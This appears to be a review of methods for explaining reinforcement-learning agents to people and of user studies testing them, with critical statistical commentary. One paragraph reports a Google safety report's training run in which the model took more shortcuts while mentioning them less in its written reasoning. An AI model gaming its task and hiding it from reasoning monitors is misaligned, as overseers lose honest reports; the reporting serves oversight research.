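*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to describe how an agent behaves in general. A program with hand-written rules describes in words every situation and action over 50 episodes, and GPT-4 Turbo summarises the patterns in this record. Its summaries vary, so the researchers generate ten and measure how close each is in meaning to the average. They choose the fifth closest, because the closest tend to be too general and the furthest too specific.

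Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of agents in small grid worlds and wrote summaries. The generated summaries covered 81 per cent of the students' points. When the students judged the generated points, they accepted 82 per cent, counting partial matches as half. The 82 per cent figure is probably generous, since agreeing with a plausible statement is easier than thinking of it.

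Some statements are easy to check. One summary gave the typical episode length as 15 to 25 steps, and the actual average was 20.25. Another included the statement that an agent "frequently checks for walls", and all the students who judged it rejected it. The agent can turn and move but has no separate action for checking, so the record couldn't have shown any checking.

In a study with 192 people, 75.5 per cent found the text better than a video of selected moments for understanding the agent. But when they had to pick the matching agent from three videos, those with text did not do significantly better on any of the three questions, though they were significantly more confident on one.

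One participant praised GPT-4 Turbo's text for revealing "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. But the agent had been trained by reinforcement learning, and nobody had written such a rule. The participant mistook GPT-4 Turbo's description of a pattern for the agent's program.

### Sending each question to the right tool

Some people could read an explanation but don't know which kind to ask for. *TalkToAgent* uses language models to choose and run existing explanation methods for them. A coordinator matches the user's question to a tool for feature importance, expected outcomes or one of three kinds of alternative behaviour. If no tool fits, the coordinator is supposed to return an error. An explainer then describes the resulting chart, using information about the water tanks and instructions for reading the chart.

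Three more language models handle questions that require new code. A coder writes it, an evaluator checks whether it does what the user asked, and a debugger gives instructions for fixing it. They have up to ten attempts. Without the debugger, the coder often got stuck on the same error.

If a reward function's code is available, the coder can also rewrite it so that it outputs the reward from each source separately, which removes an obstacle to reward decomposition. The system also needs a simulator to predict what follows an action.

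The best version chose the right tool for 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions, and the smallest language model did so for 85 per cent without example questions in its prompt. Many of the mistakes involved requests that more than one tool could handle, such as "keep the same action". The researchers created a set number of questions for each tool, so the results don't show how well the system handles a vague question such as "why did it do that?"

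The researchers relied on their own judgment of the explanations and did not test them on users. The evaluator checks the generated code, but no component checks the explainer's text, so a correct chart could still come with a wrong description.

### Following an explanation and checking it

Text makes an explanation easier to follow, but it can make errors harder to find. Someone who reads only "high confidence" has no reason to suspect that the number was 0.27. To find out, they would have to interpret the chart, which takes the technical knowledge that the text was supposed to make unnecessary. Checking a reason inferred from a decision tree takes even more knowledge, because the reader has to understand the path, know how closely the tree imitates the agent, and decide whether the purpose follows from the tests.

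When text restates a number, a fairly simple remedy is to give the figure itself. "There is a 27 per cent chance of breaking a brick in 3 steps" is as easy to read as a sentence about high confidence, and a program can check it against the original list. *TalkToAgent* shows the chart beside the text, which helps readers who can interpret the chart.

It is better to treat an inferred reason as a guess and test it against the agent's behaviour. If the engineer explores before it clears anything, it should walk past rubble while there are rooms left to visit. This test requires knowledge of the environment but no technical knowledge. Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching video clips of each pattern to the text, which would make such tests easier. If two reasons lead to the same behaviour, however, watching the agent can't show which one is right.

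Some agents are themselves language models, and the reasoning they write before acting is also generated text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to safety for one such model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, which Google takes as evidence that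 direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease. Judging by the written reasoning alone, a reader would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it was probably taking more.

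## Do the explanations help people who use them?

People can like an explanation that misleads them, and they often miss its errors. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give people a task in which they use it.

### What each test measures

| Test | What it measures | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Whether people can tell what it will do now | They may guess from the situation alone |
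| Identify the agent's goal | Whether they can tell what it is working towards | One goal may have an obvious giveaway |
| Choose between agents | Whether they can tell which one is better, or faulty | They also need to know what makes an agent good |
| Solve a task | Whether they do better themselves | They may succeed without understanding the agent |
| Rate the explanation | Whether they like it and feel they understand | The feeling may be wrong |

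Most studies that give people a task ask them to predict the agent's next action, which is easy to check. But an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so predicting one of them correctly is little evidence that a person understands where the agent is heading. Some predictions are also too easy. In the tank game used in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), nearly everyone predicted the agent's target correctly when only one enemy was left.

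The choice of test also limits which explanations researchers can try. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an explanation can't name the next action if participants have to predict it, or state the goal if they have to identify it. But someone working beside a robot may need an explanation that names its next action.

### Why ratings are not enough

Gyevnar and Towers argued in 2025 that researchers rely too much on self-reports, such as how confident people feel or how well they think they understand. These reports show what people think of an explanation, but not whether it helps them do anything. The answers can also depend on who takes part and how the researchers phrase the questions. Researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing it for its intended purpose or audience.

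They therefore want studies to measure what people do and to include a group that gets no explanation, which shows how well people can do by guessing. They would still collect ratings, because people may not use an explanation they dislike, and because comparing confidence with performance can reveal people who are sure of a wrong conclusion. Those people may be worse off than people who never saw an explanation.

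A chess-teaching experiment supports their argument. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people practised puzzles with a program that recommended moves. Some players got no explanation of the recommended move, some got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the rest got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The useful explanations improved players' scores in a later test, but players did not rate them significantly higher than the empty ones. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the experiment did not test how well a program can produce them.

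In a study with 20 people, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that a new kind of summary of how several agents work together helped participants answer questions about coordination. But participants showed only a limited preference for it over the older kind, perhaps because they were used to the older kind's flowchart style.

Recent studies often test people on a task and also ask them for ratings. In *ReShap* (2026), participants work out an agent's next action from a readable policy, then watch clips of agents and rate how much they trust them on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper calls the rating a test of trust calibration, but a rating alone can't show whether an agent deserves that trust.

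### Identifying the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers and colleagues put the case for objective measures into practice in 2025. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* with different rewards:

- **Eat dots:** 1 for each dot.
- **Eat pills and ghosts:** 1 for each energy pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
- **Survive:** 0.5 for every step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for every step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

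The 100 participants saw a screen from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and had to say which of the four goals that agent had. The explanation was one of four kinds: a video of what the agent did in a similar situation, a written summary of the rewards it expected (with a chart), a sentence naming its next action, or a SARFA saliency map. Each person answered four questions for each kind, in random order, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

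The table gives the number of correct answers for each goal, out of about 100.

| Explanation | Eat dots | Eat pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved video | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% |
| Reward summary | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% |
| Next action | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% |

The video was the most useful. With it, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with nine for the reward summaries, eight for the next action and five for the saliency maps. About five in 100 would manage this by guessing. Even with the video, people confused similar goals. When the agent was eating dots, more people said that it was after pills and ghosts (46) than gave the right answer (41).

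People shown the saliency maps did no better than guessing at identifying the agent's goal, and for every goal the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, 37 people thought it was trying to eat dots and 16 answered correctly. Towers suggests that a map works only if the parts of the screen that people think matter for a given goal are the same parts that matter to the neural network's output.

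People who saw only the next action tended to assume that the agent wanted to survive. They gave that answer 144 times out of 400, which accounts for part of their apparent success with the agent that did want to survive. They may have found it hard to believe that an agent would want to die. The next action was also often ambiguous, since agents with different goals can make the same move.

### Did only one explanation beat chance?

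The reward summaries did better than chance overall, although the abstract states that only one of the four methods did. They led to 140 correct answers out of 400, when guessing would give about 100. Guessing would produce 140 or more less than once in 100,000 tries. The figures fit the discussion's narrower claim much better, that only the video was significantly better than chance for *all* the goals.

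Still, the summaries' success came mostly from one agent, the one that tries to lose a life. It is the only agent that expects negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. It accounted for about 26 of the 40 correct answers beyond what guessing would give. For the other three agents, people were right 30 per cent of the time.

Even that 30 per cent doesn't show that people could tell those three goals apart. Participants could rule out "lose a life" when the rewards were positive, and usually did. In the 275 cases where they chose one of the other goals for an agent with positive rewards, they were right 89 times, or 32 per cent, about the same as the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three goals. So the summaries apparently helped people notice only whether the rewards were positive or negative. Someone who always used this clue and otherwise guessed would average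 50 per cent, almost as much as people achieved with the video.

The same goal accounts for the whole difference between the two explanations in words. Without it, the reward summaries and the next-action sentences each led to 89 correct answers. This weakens the broader conclusion that explanations of the future work better than explanations of the present, because the remaining evidence comes from the video.

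The video showed the agent moving, while participants given the other explanations had to imagine the movement from a sentence, a chart or a still image. One participant complained that the saliency map was much harder to interpret without movement. Any short clip of the agent chasing ghosts might have been enough. The study had no group that watched a randomly chosen clip of the same agent, so it doesn't show whether finding a similar situation helped.

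Towers also designed the two methods that came first and second, as is common in the field. This doesn't make the results wrong, but researchers usually know best how to present their own methods, and they choose the test. The test here was identifying a goal, which favours explanations about the future.

### How sure people were

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. After finishing with each kind of explanation, they rated how well it helped them understand the agent's goal. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident".

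| Explanation | Confident answers, out of 400 | Correct when confident | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved video | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward summary | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

Across all four kinds of explanation, people were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 326 of those (38 per cent) were right. When they were less sure, they were right 31 per cent of the time. Confidence was therefore only a weak sign that an answer was right, and most confident answers were wrong. With the saliency maps, even confident answers were no more accurate than guesses.

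Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. The correlation between a person's average confidence and accuracy was 0.159, so differences in confidence accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

Participants rated the video, the most helpful method, highest, but they rated the next-action sentence almost as highly even though it barely helped them. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and participants may have confused understanding the sentence with understanding the agent's goal. They rated the reward summaries lowest, and some commented that the charts were hard to interpret, though one liked them as a way to see into the agent's "mind".

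### Whether experience or effort made a difference

Participants' backgrounds made little difference to their overall accuracy. The 61 people with no experience of AI were right 36.2 per cent of the time, and the 39 with some experience were right 33.0 per cent of the time. Those who knew *Ms. Pac-Man* well scored 34.6 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for those who had played once or twice. Only three people had never played, too few to show how newcomers would do. These figures combine all four explanations, so technical knowledge could still have helped with the reward summaries alone.

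Towers also tried to predict people's accuracy from their age, gender, education and experience together. These accounted for 22 per cent of the differences in accuracy, but with so many categories and only 100 people, chance alone would account for about 13 per cent on average.

Effort may have mattered more. The correlation between accuracy and total time spent was 0.325, twice as strong as the correlation between accuracy and confidence. Nearly everyone who spent more than eight minutes on the questions scored above 35 per cent. Participants took over 30 seconds on the first question and about 15 on the last, with no change in accuracy. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn.

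The study had no attention checks. If Towers and colleagues ran it again, they would add them, explain the methods more clearly, and ask more questions about each method. Some of the poor results may therefore reflect hurried participants or unclear instructions, although these problems affected the video as well.

### Saliency maps and reward bars in a tank game

Anderson and colleagues tested the same people in two ways, so their study is especially useful for comparing tests. The 124 participants, mostly students who had never taken an AI course, spent about two hours in a laboratory. They watched an agent that controls a tank and repeatedly decides what to attack. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars (reward decomposition drawn as a bar chart), a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

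At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. The study doesn't show that both together are better than reward bars alone. The two groups that saw reward bars, taken together, also described the agent significantly better than the other participants. The corresponding advantage for saliency maps was smaller and not statistically significant.

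The reward bars also exposed a flaw that people couldn't see in the agent's behaviour. The agent never attacked its own side if it had a choice, but it still predicted large penalties for such attacks. It had learned these values during training, when it sometimes attacked targets at random. Eight participants noticed the exaggerated predictions, and all eight had seen the bars. The evidence that maps revealed something people would otherwise miss is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps, but so had half of all participants.

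The results were quite different when participants predicted the agent's next target. Each of the four groups, including the one with no explanation, did best at some decisions. At three decisions, the group with no explanation did best and the group with both explanations did worst. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine what the maps had shown about health and about friends and enemies, and chose the wrong target.

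Reward bars helped people predict one odd behaviour. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, and none of its six types of reward was for hitting a tank. People who had seen the bars predicted its choice more accurately in all three decisions involving enemy tanks, but in two of them no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four targets.

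The explanations also took effort to use. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only maps, and people who saw both felt more rushed than the effects of each explanation alone would suggest. The group with both also saw four times as many maps as the group with only maps, so the study can't separate the effect of combining explanations from the effect of showing more maps.

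Each group had about 31 people, so some changes in ranking from one decision to the next are bound to be due to chance. The difference between describing and predicting is more convincing because it doesn't depend on any single decision. Some people with reward bars tried to predict the agent's action by imagining the next set of bars. They paid less attention to the current state of the game, which might explain why understanding the agent's priorities didn't reliably help them predict its next move.

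### Working out what an agent prefers

Reward bars did much better when the question was about rewards. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare an agent's priorities, such as whether it gave more weight to driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane. They tested 127 people on a highway simulator and 159 on *Ms. Pac-Man*.

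Some participants watched short clips of the agent, and others saw still images with reward bars. The researchers chose which moments to show either at random or with a program called HIGHLIGHTS, which picked moments when the agent's choice made a large difference to its Q-value.

In both games, people who saw reward bars identified the agent's priorities significantly better than people who saw clips. Clips of important moments helped people more than clips of random moments in *Ms. Pac-Man*, but not in the highway game. Showing the bars at important moments rather than random ones brought no significant improvement overall, though it may have helped when two priorities were close. For example, one driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its priorities correctly 55 per cent of the time with bars at important moments and 44 per cent with bars at random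 moments, compared with 26 per cent with clips of important moments and 18 per cent with clips of random ones. With groups this small, the difference between 55 and 44 per cent could easily be due to chance.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have suited this task too well. To say whether Ms. Pac-Man prefers pills or ghosts, a person can compare the bar for pills with the bar for ghosts. The reward summaries in the goal-identification study described the size and timing of rewards, so participants had to work out what the rewards were for. Together, the studies suggest that people can use information about rewards if it includes their source, but a direct comparison would require the same agents and question.

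The bars did not make people more satisfied or confident than the clips did. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, average satisfaction ratings for bars and for clips of important moments were all between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, although people with the bars did significantly better on the task.

### When a saliency map helps solve a chess puzzle

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an explanation helps people perform better themselves. In its experiment, 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000 received 15 puzzles with either no saliency map or one of three kinds. Towers cites this experiment under the name of Gupta, one of the paper's authors.

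| Saliency map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102 seconds |

The paper's text describes the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method as slightly better than no map, but in the table players solved less than half as many puzzles with them and took longer. The introduction also claims that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25 per cent over existing methods, which doesn't match either comparison in the table. The 24.60 per cent figure may therefore be a mistake. SARFA's advantage over no map doesn't depend on that figure, but the paper reports no statistical test for the advantage.

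The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible moves. The version used did not learn by reinforcement, but SARFA can still explain its moves because the method needs only a value for each one. The maps also gave players a hint, because each puzzle has one correct solution and the maps marked the pieces involved in Stockfish's move. A player could use the hint to find the solution without learning anything about how Stockfish chooses its moves.

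### How far the ranking depends on the question

SARFA gave the best results of any map in the chess study but did no better than guessing in the goal-identification study. The difference in tasks is a good explanation, because knowing which pieces matter to a move helps a player find the move, but knowing which parts of a maze matter to the next step doesn't show why Ms. Pac-Man is going there. But the studies also used different games, agents and participants, and compared SARFA with different alternatives. In particular, strong chess players have far more knowledge to help them interpret a marked chessboard than most people have for a marked maze.

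Comparisons within a study avoid this problem. In the tank game, people given both explanations described the agent best but made the worst predictions at some decisions. In the *Ms. Pac-Man* study, which explanation worked better depended on the agent's goal. People gave more correct answers with the next-action sentence than with the reward summary when the goal was to survive (46 against 27), but fewer when the goal was to die (26 against 51). This reversal was partly due to the minus sign and people's habit of answering "survive", so it reflects the test as much as the explanations.

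These results are good evidence against a single ranking of explanations for every purpose, but much weaker evidence for any particular ranking, such as reward bars being best for showing priorities and videos for showing goals, because each of those findings comes from one or two games and a few agents. To establish such a ranking, researchers would have to give comparable groups of people the same explanations of the same agents and set each group several tasks. They would also need to separate the effect of the content from that of the medium. For example, they could compare a video of the agent's expected future with a video of its past, or show the same expected rewards to one group as a chart and to another as a sentence.

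## How much must a reader know to use each kind?

A method for explaining an agent can require readers to have both technical knowledge and knowledge of the environment. Readers will get little from a chart of expected rewards if they don't know what an expected reward is, or from a video of a submarine game if they don't know what the submarine is for. A method can also require annotation from its builder, who can supply some of the knowledge readers lack.

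### What each method demands

| Method | Environment knowledge | Technical knowledge | Builder's annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief maps | High: the reader must recognise the places on the map and know why they matter | Medium: the route is plain, but each number mixes delay with probability | Low: no labels, though someone must divide continuous quantities into bands |
| Causal chains | Medium: the reader must know what a barracks or a supply depot is | Low: the reasons are in words | High: someone must draw the graph, or at least choose its variables |
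| Reward sequences | Medium: the reader must know what earns a reward | High: the reader must understand expected rewards and discounting | None: the numbers come from the agent |
| Reward bars | Medium: the bars have names, but the reader must know what those things do in the task | Medium: the reader must compare predicted totals | Medium: someone must separate the sources of reward and name them |
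| Retrieved video | High: the viewer must infer the goal from the agent's movements | Low: the video is ordinary play | None without captions, medium with them |
| Counterfactual images | High: the viewer must see which change matters and whether the scene is possible | Low: the viewer need only know that the agent acts differently in the altered scene | Low: recordings of play are enough |
| Generated text | Low: the text can include the rules of the task | Low to read, high to check | Medium: someone must write the prompt, a description of the task and often some examples |

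No user study of these methods measured all three demands, so the grades are judgements based on how each method works. They also leave out what it takes to train an agent to produce belief maps or reward sequences.

The high grade for video is the most open to doubt. Towers's students liked the videos about as much on Seaquest, which few of them knew, as on more familiar games. Saliency maps need no annotation, but their ratings fell more on Seaquest. Towers suggests this is because a viewer has to know a game to understand why the agent focuses on one part of the screen. However, the students only gave ratings. People who had to name a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent's goal from a video were wrong almost half the time, although nearly all of them had played the game.

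### Who supplies the missing knowledge

Suppose a newcomer to *StarCraft II* sees an agent build a supply depot. If someone has drawn a causal graph of the game, she can get an automatically generated explanation that the depot will help the agent destroy enemy units. A video of a similar moment requires no graph, but she would see only a building go up and soldiers appear later, and would have to guess the connection. To use a chart of the reward the agent expects at each step, she would have to learn what expected reward means, and she still wouldn't know what the depot is for.

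The builder makes a causal graph once for each environment, but every new reader has to learn to read the chart. The graph is therefore worth building for a product with thousands of users and rules that rarely change. A developer who wants to check one odd decision in a prototype will probably save time by learning to read the chart. Another option is to teach the readers, as Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller did with their strategy-game players.

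Readers who rely on annotations also have to trust that the builder got them right. Those who need the annotations most are the least likely to notice a mistake in a caption or a causal arrow.

An explanation can lower the total of the three demands by containing less information. For example, a sentence that names the agent's next action needs almost no annotation or expertise, but it barely helped people identify the agent's goal. So when a method becomes easier for both reader and builder, it is worth checking what information its explanations now leave out.

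### Turning a Q-value into a chance of success

Few people can use the explanation that a robot moved right "because it has a Q-value of 0.621". *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) replaces the Q-value with the robot's probability of completing its task, such as an 89.7 per cent chance of reaching the table, and describes three ways to estimate this probability.

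The memory-based method counts. The robot records its actions, and when it reaches the goal, the program calculates

$$P_s = \frac{T_s}{T_t}$$

*T*<sub>t</sub> is the number of times the robot has taken a given action in a given state, and *T*<sub>s</sub> is the number of those times that were part of a successful run. If the robot has turned right at a doorway 40 times and then reached the table in 30 of those runs, the estimated chance of success is 75 per cent. The counts may include clumsy runs from early in training, which would make the estimate too low for the finished robot.

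The learning-based method trains a second estimate alongside the Q-value:

$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) + \alpha\big(\varphi + P(s',a') - P(s,a)\big)$$

Here φ is 1 when the task ends in success and 0 otherwise, and it replaces the reward in the Q-value update. The update has no discount factor, so a success counts equally however far away it is.

The introspection-based method needs no extra memory or training, because it converts the Q-value directly:

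$$\hat{P}_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R_T} + 1$$

*R*<sub>T</sub> is the total reward for finishing the task, and the program limits the result to between 0 and 1. When *R*<sub>T</sub> is 1, a Q-value of 0.621 becomes 0.897, the figure the robot reported.

This last method is convenient, but its result can be far from the true probability. Suppose an action has a one-in-four chance of reaching the table at once and otherwise ends the attempt with no reward. Its Q-value is 0.25, which the formula converts to a 70 per cent chance of success. The formula also fails for negative Q-values, which have no logarithm. In one of the researchers' scenarios, a robot on an island moved east with a Q-value of −0.411 and a 65.6 per cent chance of success, so that percentage must have come from another method, presumably the memory-based one. The example still shows why translating Q-values is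 useful, because most people would take −0.411 for a bad sign.

### Did people prefer the percentage?

Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people online and analysed the answers of 183, excluding those who finished the survey in under five minutes. Each person saw eight robot actions in four scenarios, which ranged from the grid-shaped island to videos of a real humanoid robot. For each action, they saw an explanation with either a Q-value or a probability, chosen at random, and rated the explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10.

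| Participants | Q-value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 84 novices (rated their machine-learning expertise 0 to 2 out of 10) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 22 experts (rated it 8 to 10) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The novices found the Q-values nearly useless and the percentages helpful, while the experts were content with both. Novices rated answers that compared the action with an alternative slightly higher than the percentages (7.88 against 7.25). Experts rated them slightly lower (8.15 against 8.58), but with 22 people that difference may be due to chance. The paper's significance tests compare each explanation's rating with the midpoint of the scale, not with another explanation's rating, but the novices' 5.6-point gap between Q-values and percentages is convincing anyway.

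The cause of the gap is less clear. The percentage came with a goal, such as "reaching the table", while the Q-value came with no explanation of what it measured. Participants might also have rated a Q-value explanation quite well if it had been worded "this action has a high score for reaching the table". And because participants only rated the explanations, the study doesn't show that the percentages helped novices understand the robot.

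### What the percentage leaves out

A probability of success has no timing, and timing can decide the agent's choice. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for arriving and has a discount factor of 0.95. The short route takes 3 steps and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The long route takes 30 steps and succeeds 98 per cent of the time. The Q-values are:

- Short: 0.95 × 0.95² = 0.86
- Long: 0.98 × 0.95²⁹ = 0.22

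The robot takes the short route, although the long one is more likely to succeed. An explanation using the true probabilities would seem to contradict this choice and confuse people. The introspection-based formula avoids the contradiction because it never gives a lower percentage to an action with a higher Q-value. It gives the short route a 97 per cent chance of success and the long one 67 per cent. These figures agree with the robot's choice, but the second is wrong by 31 points.

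The builder has to choose between showing true probabilities and showing percentages that match the robot's preferences. True probabilities are better for a passenger or a customer, as long as the explanation also gives the time, as in "95 per cent in 3 steps, against 98 per cent in 30". A reader needs no technical knowledge to follow this comparison, and it makes the robot's choice understandable.

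The percentage also treats all failures alike. A robot may choose a slightly less reliable route because failure there means arriving late, while failure on the other route means falling down the stairs. Many tasks also have no clear point of success. A car on a motorway or an agent collecting points in *Ms. Pac-Man* can do better or worse indefinitely, so the builder would first have to decide what counts as success, which is another form of annotation.

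### One driving policy in four formats

A change of format can also affect how much readers must know, even if the content stays the same. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested this on 231 people with a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car's policy was a decision tree three levels deep, chosen from 200 policies that people had specified in earlier research. Each participant received the complete policy in one of four formats:

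- the tree itself, drawn as a diagram
- a paragraph of text generated from the tree
- a simplified text with clearer wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. In half of the conditions the car reached the finish line and in half it crashed, although the policy was the same. Participants then watched four short clips and predicted the car's next few actions, choosing from five options and rating their confidence. They did this again with the explanation in front of them, then filled in a questionnaire.

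The main score is the total with the explanation minus the total without it. Each correct answer adds the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, to the total, and each wrong answer subtracts it. Someone who goes from a wrong answer at 0.6 confidence to a right one at 0.8 gains 1.4 points on that question.

Participants did best with the tree. They answered an estimated 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than with the basic text. On the main score, they scored 2.5 points higher with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.4 points higher with the program than with the simplified text. Yet they rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program. Only the program, not the tree, scored significantly worse for ease of use. No format had a significant effect on trust.

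The results varied with people's experience in computer science. Compared with more experienced people, those with little experience did relatively better with the simplified text on the main score, by an estimated 2.2 points against the tree and 1.4 against the program. The tree's advantage therefore depended on experience, but this doesn't mean that less experienced people predicted better with the text than with the tree. More experienced people also saw less advantage in text over code when they rated usefulness. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference.

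The crash video worsened people's attitude to the car but had no significant effect on their scores. A bad first impression may therefore put people off an explanation they are able to use.

Most adults know how cars should behave on a highway, so the study is better evidence about technical knowledge than about environment knowledge. However, only 46 of the 231 participants rated themselves as having any computer science experience, and someone can program well without knowing any reinforcement learning. All four formats also describe the same small policy, so the results don't show whether a novice would do better with a video, a reward chart or a counterfactual image.

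### How little is known about experts and novices

Towers knew of no survey that had tested explanations on researchers, even for methods meant to help researchers debug their agents. He says the field can't yet answer whether some methods work better for academics than for the public. His own *Ms. Pac-Man* study compared people with and without AI experience and found that people's backgrounds predicted accuracy poorly, but it did not recruit specialists. The strategy-game players who tried *CausalXRL* and the graduate students who judged *SySLLM* were specialists, but neither test included novices for comparison.

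Cost is one likely reason. According to Bekkemoen, the most accurate way to evaluate an explanation is to test it with the intended users on their real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses, but this is also the most expensive way. Online volunteers playing simple games are much easier to find. As a result, there is good evidence that novices dislike Q-values and some evidence that programming experience affects which format works, but hardly any on whether experts get more out of the methods designed for them.

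### What developers, regulators and everyday users can bring

Developers usually have the technical knowledge to read reward sequences, and they can retrain the agent to get them and add labels themselves. But they may lack knowledge of the environment. An engineer working on a hospital agent may understand its Q-values perfectly and still not notice that it is recommending a dangerous dose. For such an agent, a doctor has to help interpret the explanation or write the annotations.

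Regulators and safety assessors have a different problem, because they are checking someone else's work. A causal graph drawn by the manufacturer saves them effort only if they can trust the graph. Otherwise it is one more thing to inspect. In *xSRL* (2025), Shefin, Rahman and colleagues set out what explanations should provide when mistakes can hurt people:

- an account of the whole policy, especially for people new to reinforcement learning
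- the reasons for particular decisions
- wording that takes little effort to understand, preferably plain language
- tests of whether the explanation matches the agent
- an analysis of how the agent's decisions change when someone attacks it.

They also want developers to be able to use the explanations to find faults and repair them.

Their own method attaches two numbers to each action, one for the expected task reward and one for the expected penalty for breaking safety rules. It places these on a graph that groups similar situations and shows how the agent moves between them. People must supply the descriptions that the program uses to label each group. In a study with 270 participants, some saw only the numbers, some only the graph, and some both. The researchers explained Q-values to everyone in everyday language, then asked what the agent would do in a risky situation, why, and whether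 it would reach its goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct for unsafe agents | Correct for safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 48% | 69% |
| Graph only | 60% | 74% |
| Both | 60% | 77% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that combining the graph with the numbers works best, but it did so only for the safe agents, and by less than four points. For the unsafe agents, where an overseer most needs help, adding the numbers to the graph made no difference. The numbers alone gave the worst results for both kinds of agent, even after participants were taught what the numbers meant.

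The graphs predicted the agent's action 63 per cent of the time under normal conditions, 43 per cent under attack, and only 32 to 34 per cent for the three agents with safety mechanisms. Readers can therefore answer questions from such a graph quite well and still be wrong about what the agent will do next. A regulator should ask for these fidelity figures along with the graph, and treat a low figure as a reason to test the agent directly.

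Everyday users rarely have technical knowledge, and nobody will retrain an agent for them, but they often know the environment well, as a passenger knows what a wet road is or the owner of a can-collecting robot knows the office. They can use explanations in words, or a probability of success with a time attached, if someone else has checked them. Bekkemoen adds that an explanation can be limited to things its reader can change, such as the charge of the robot's battery.
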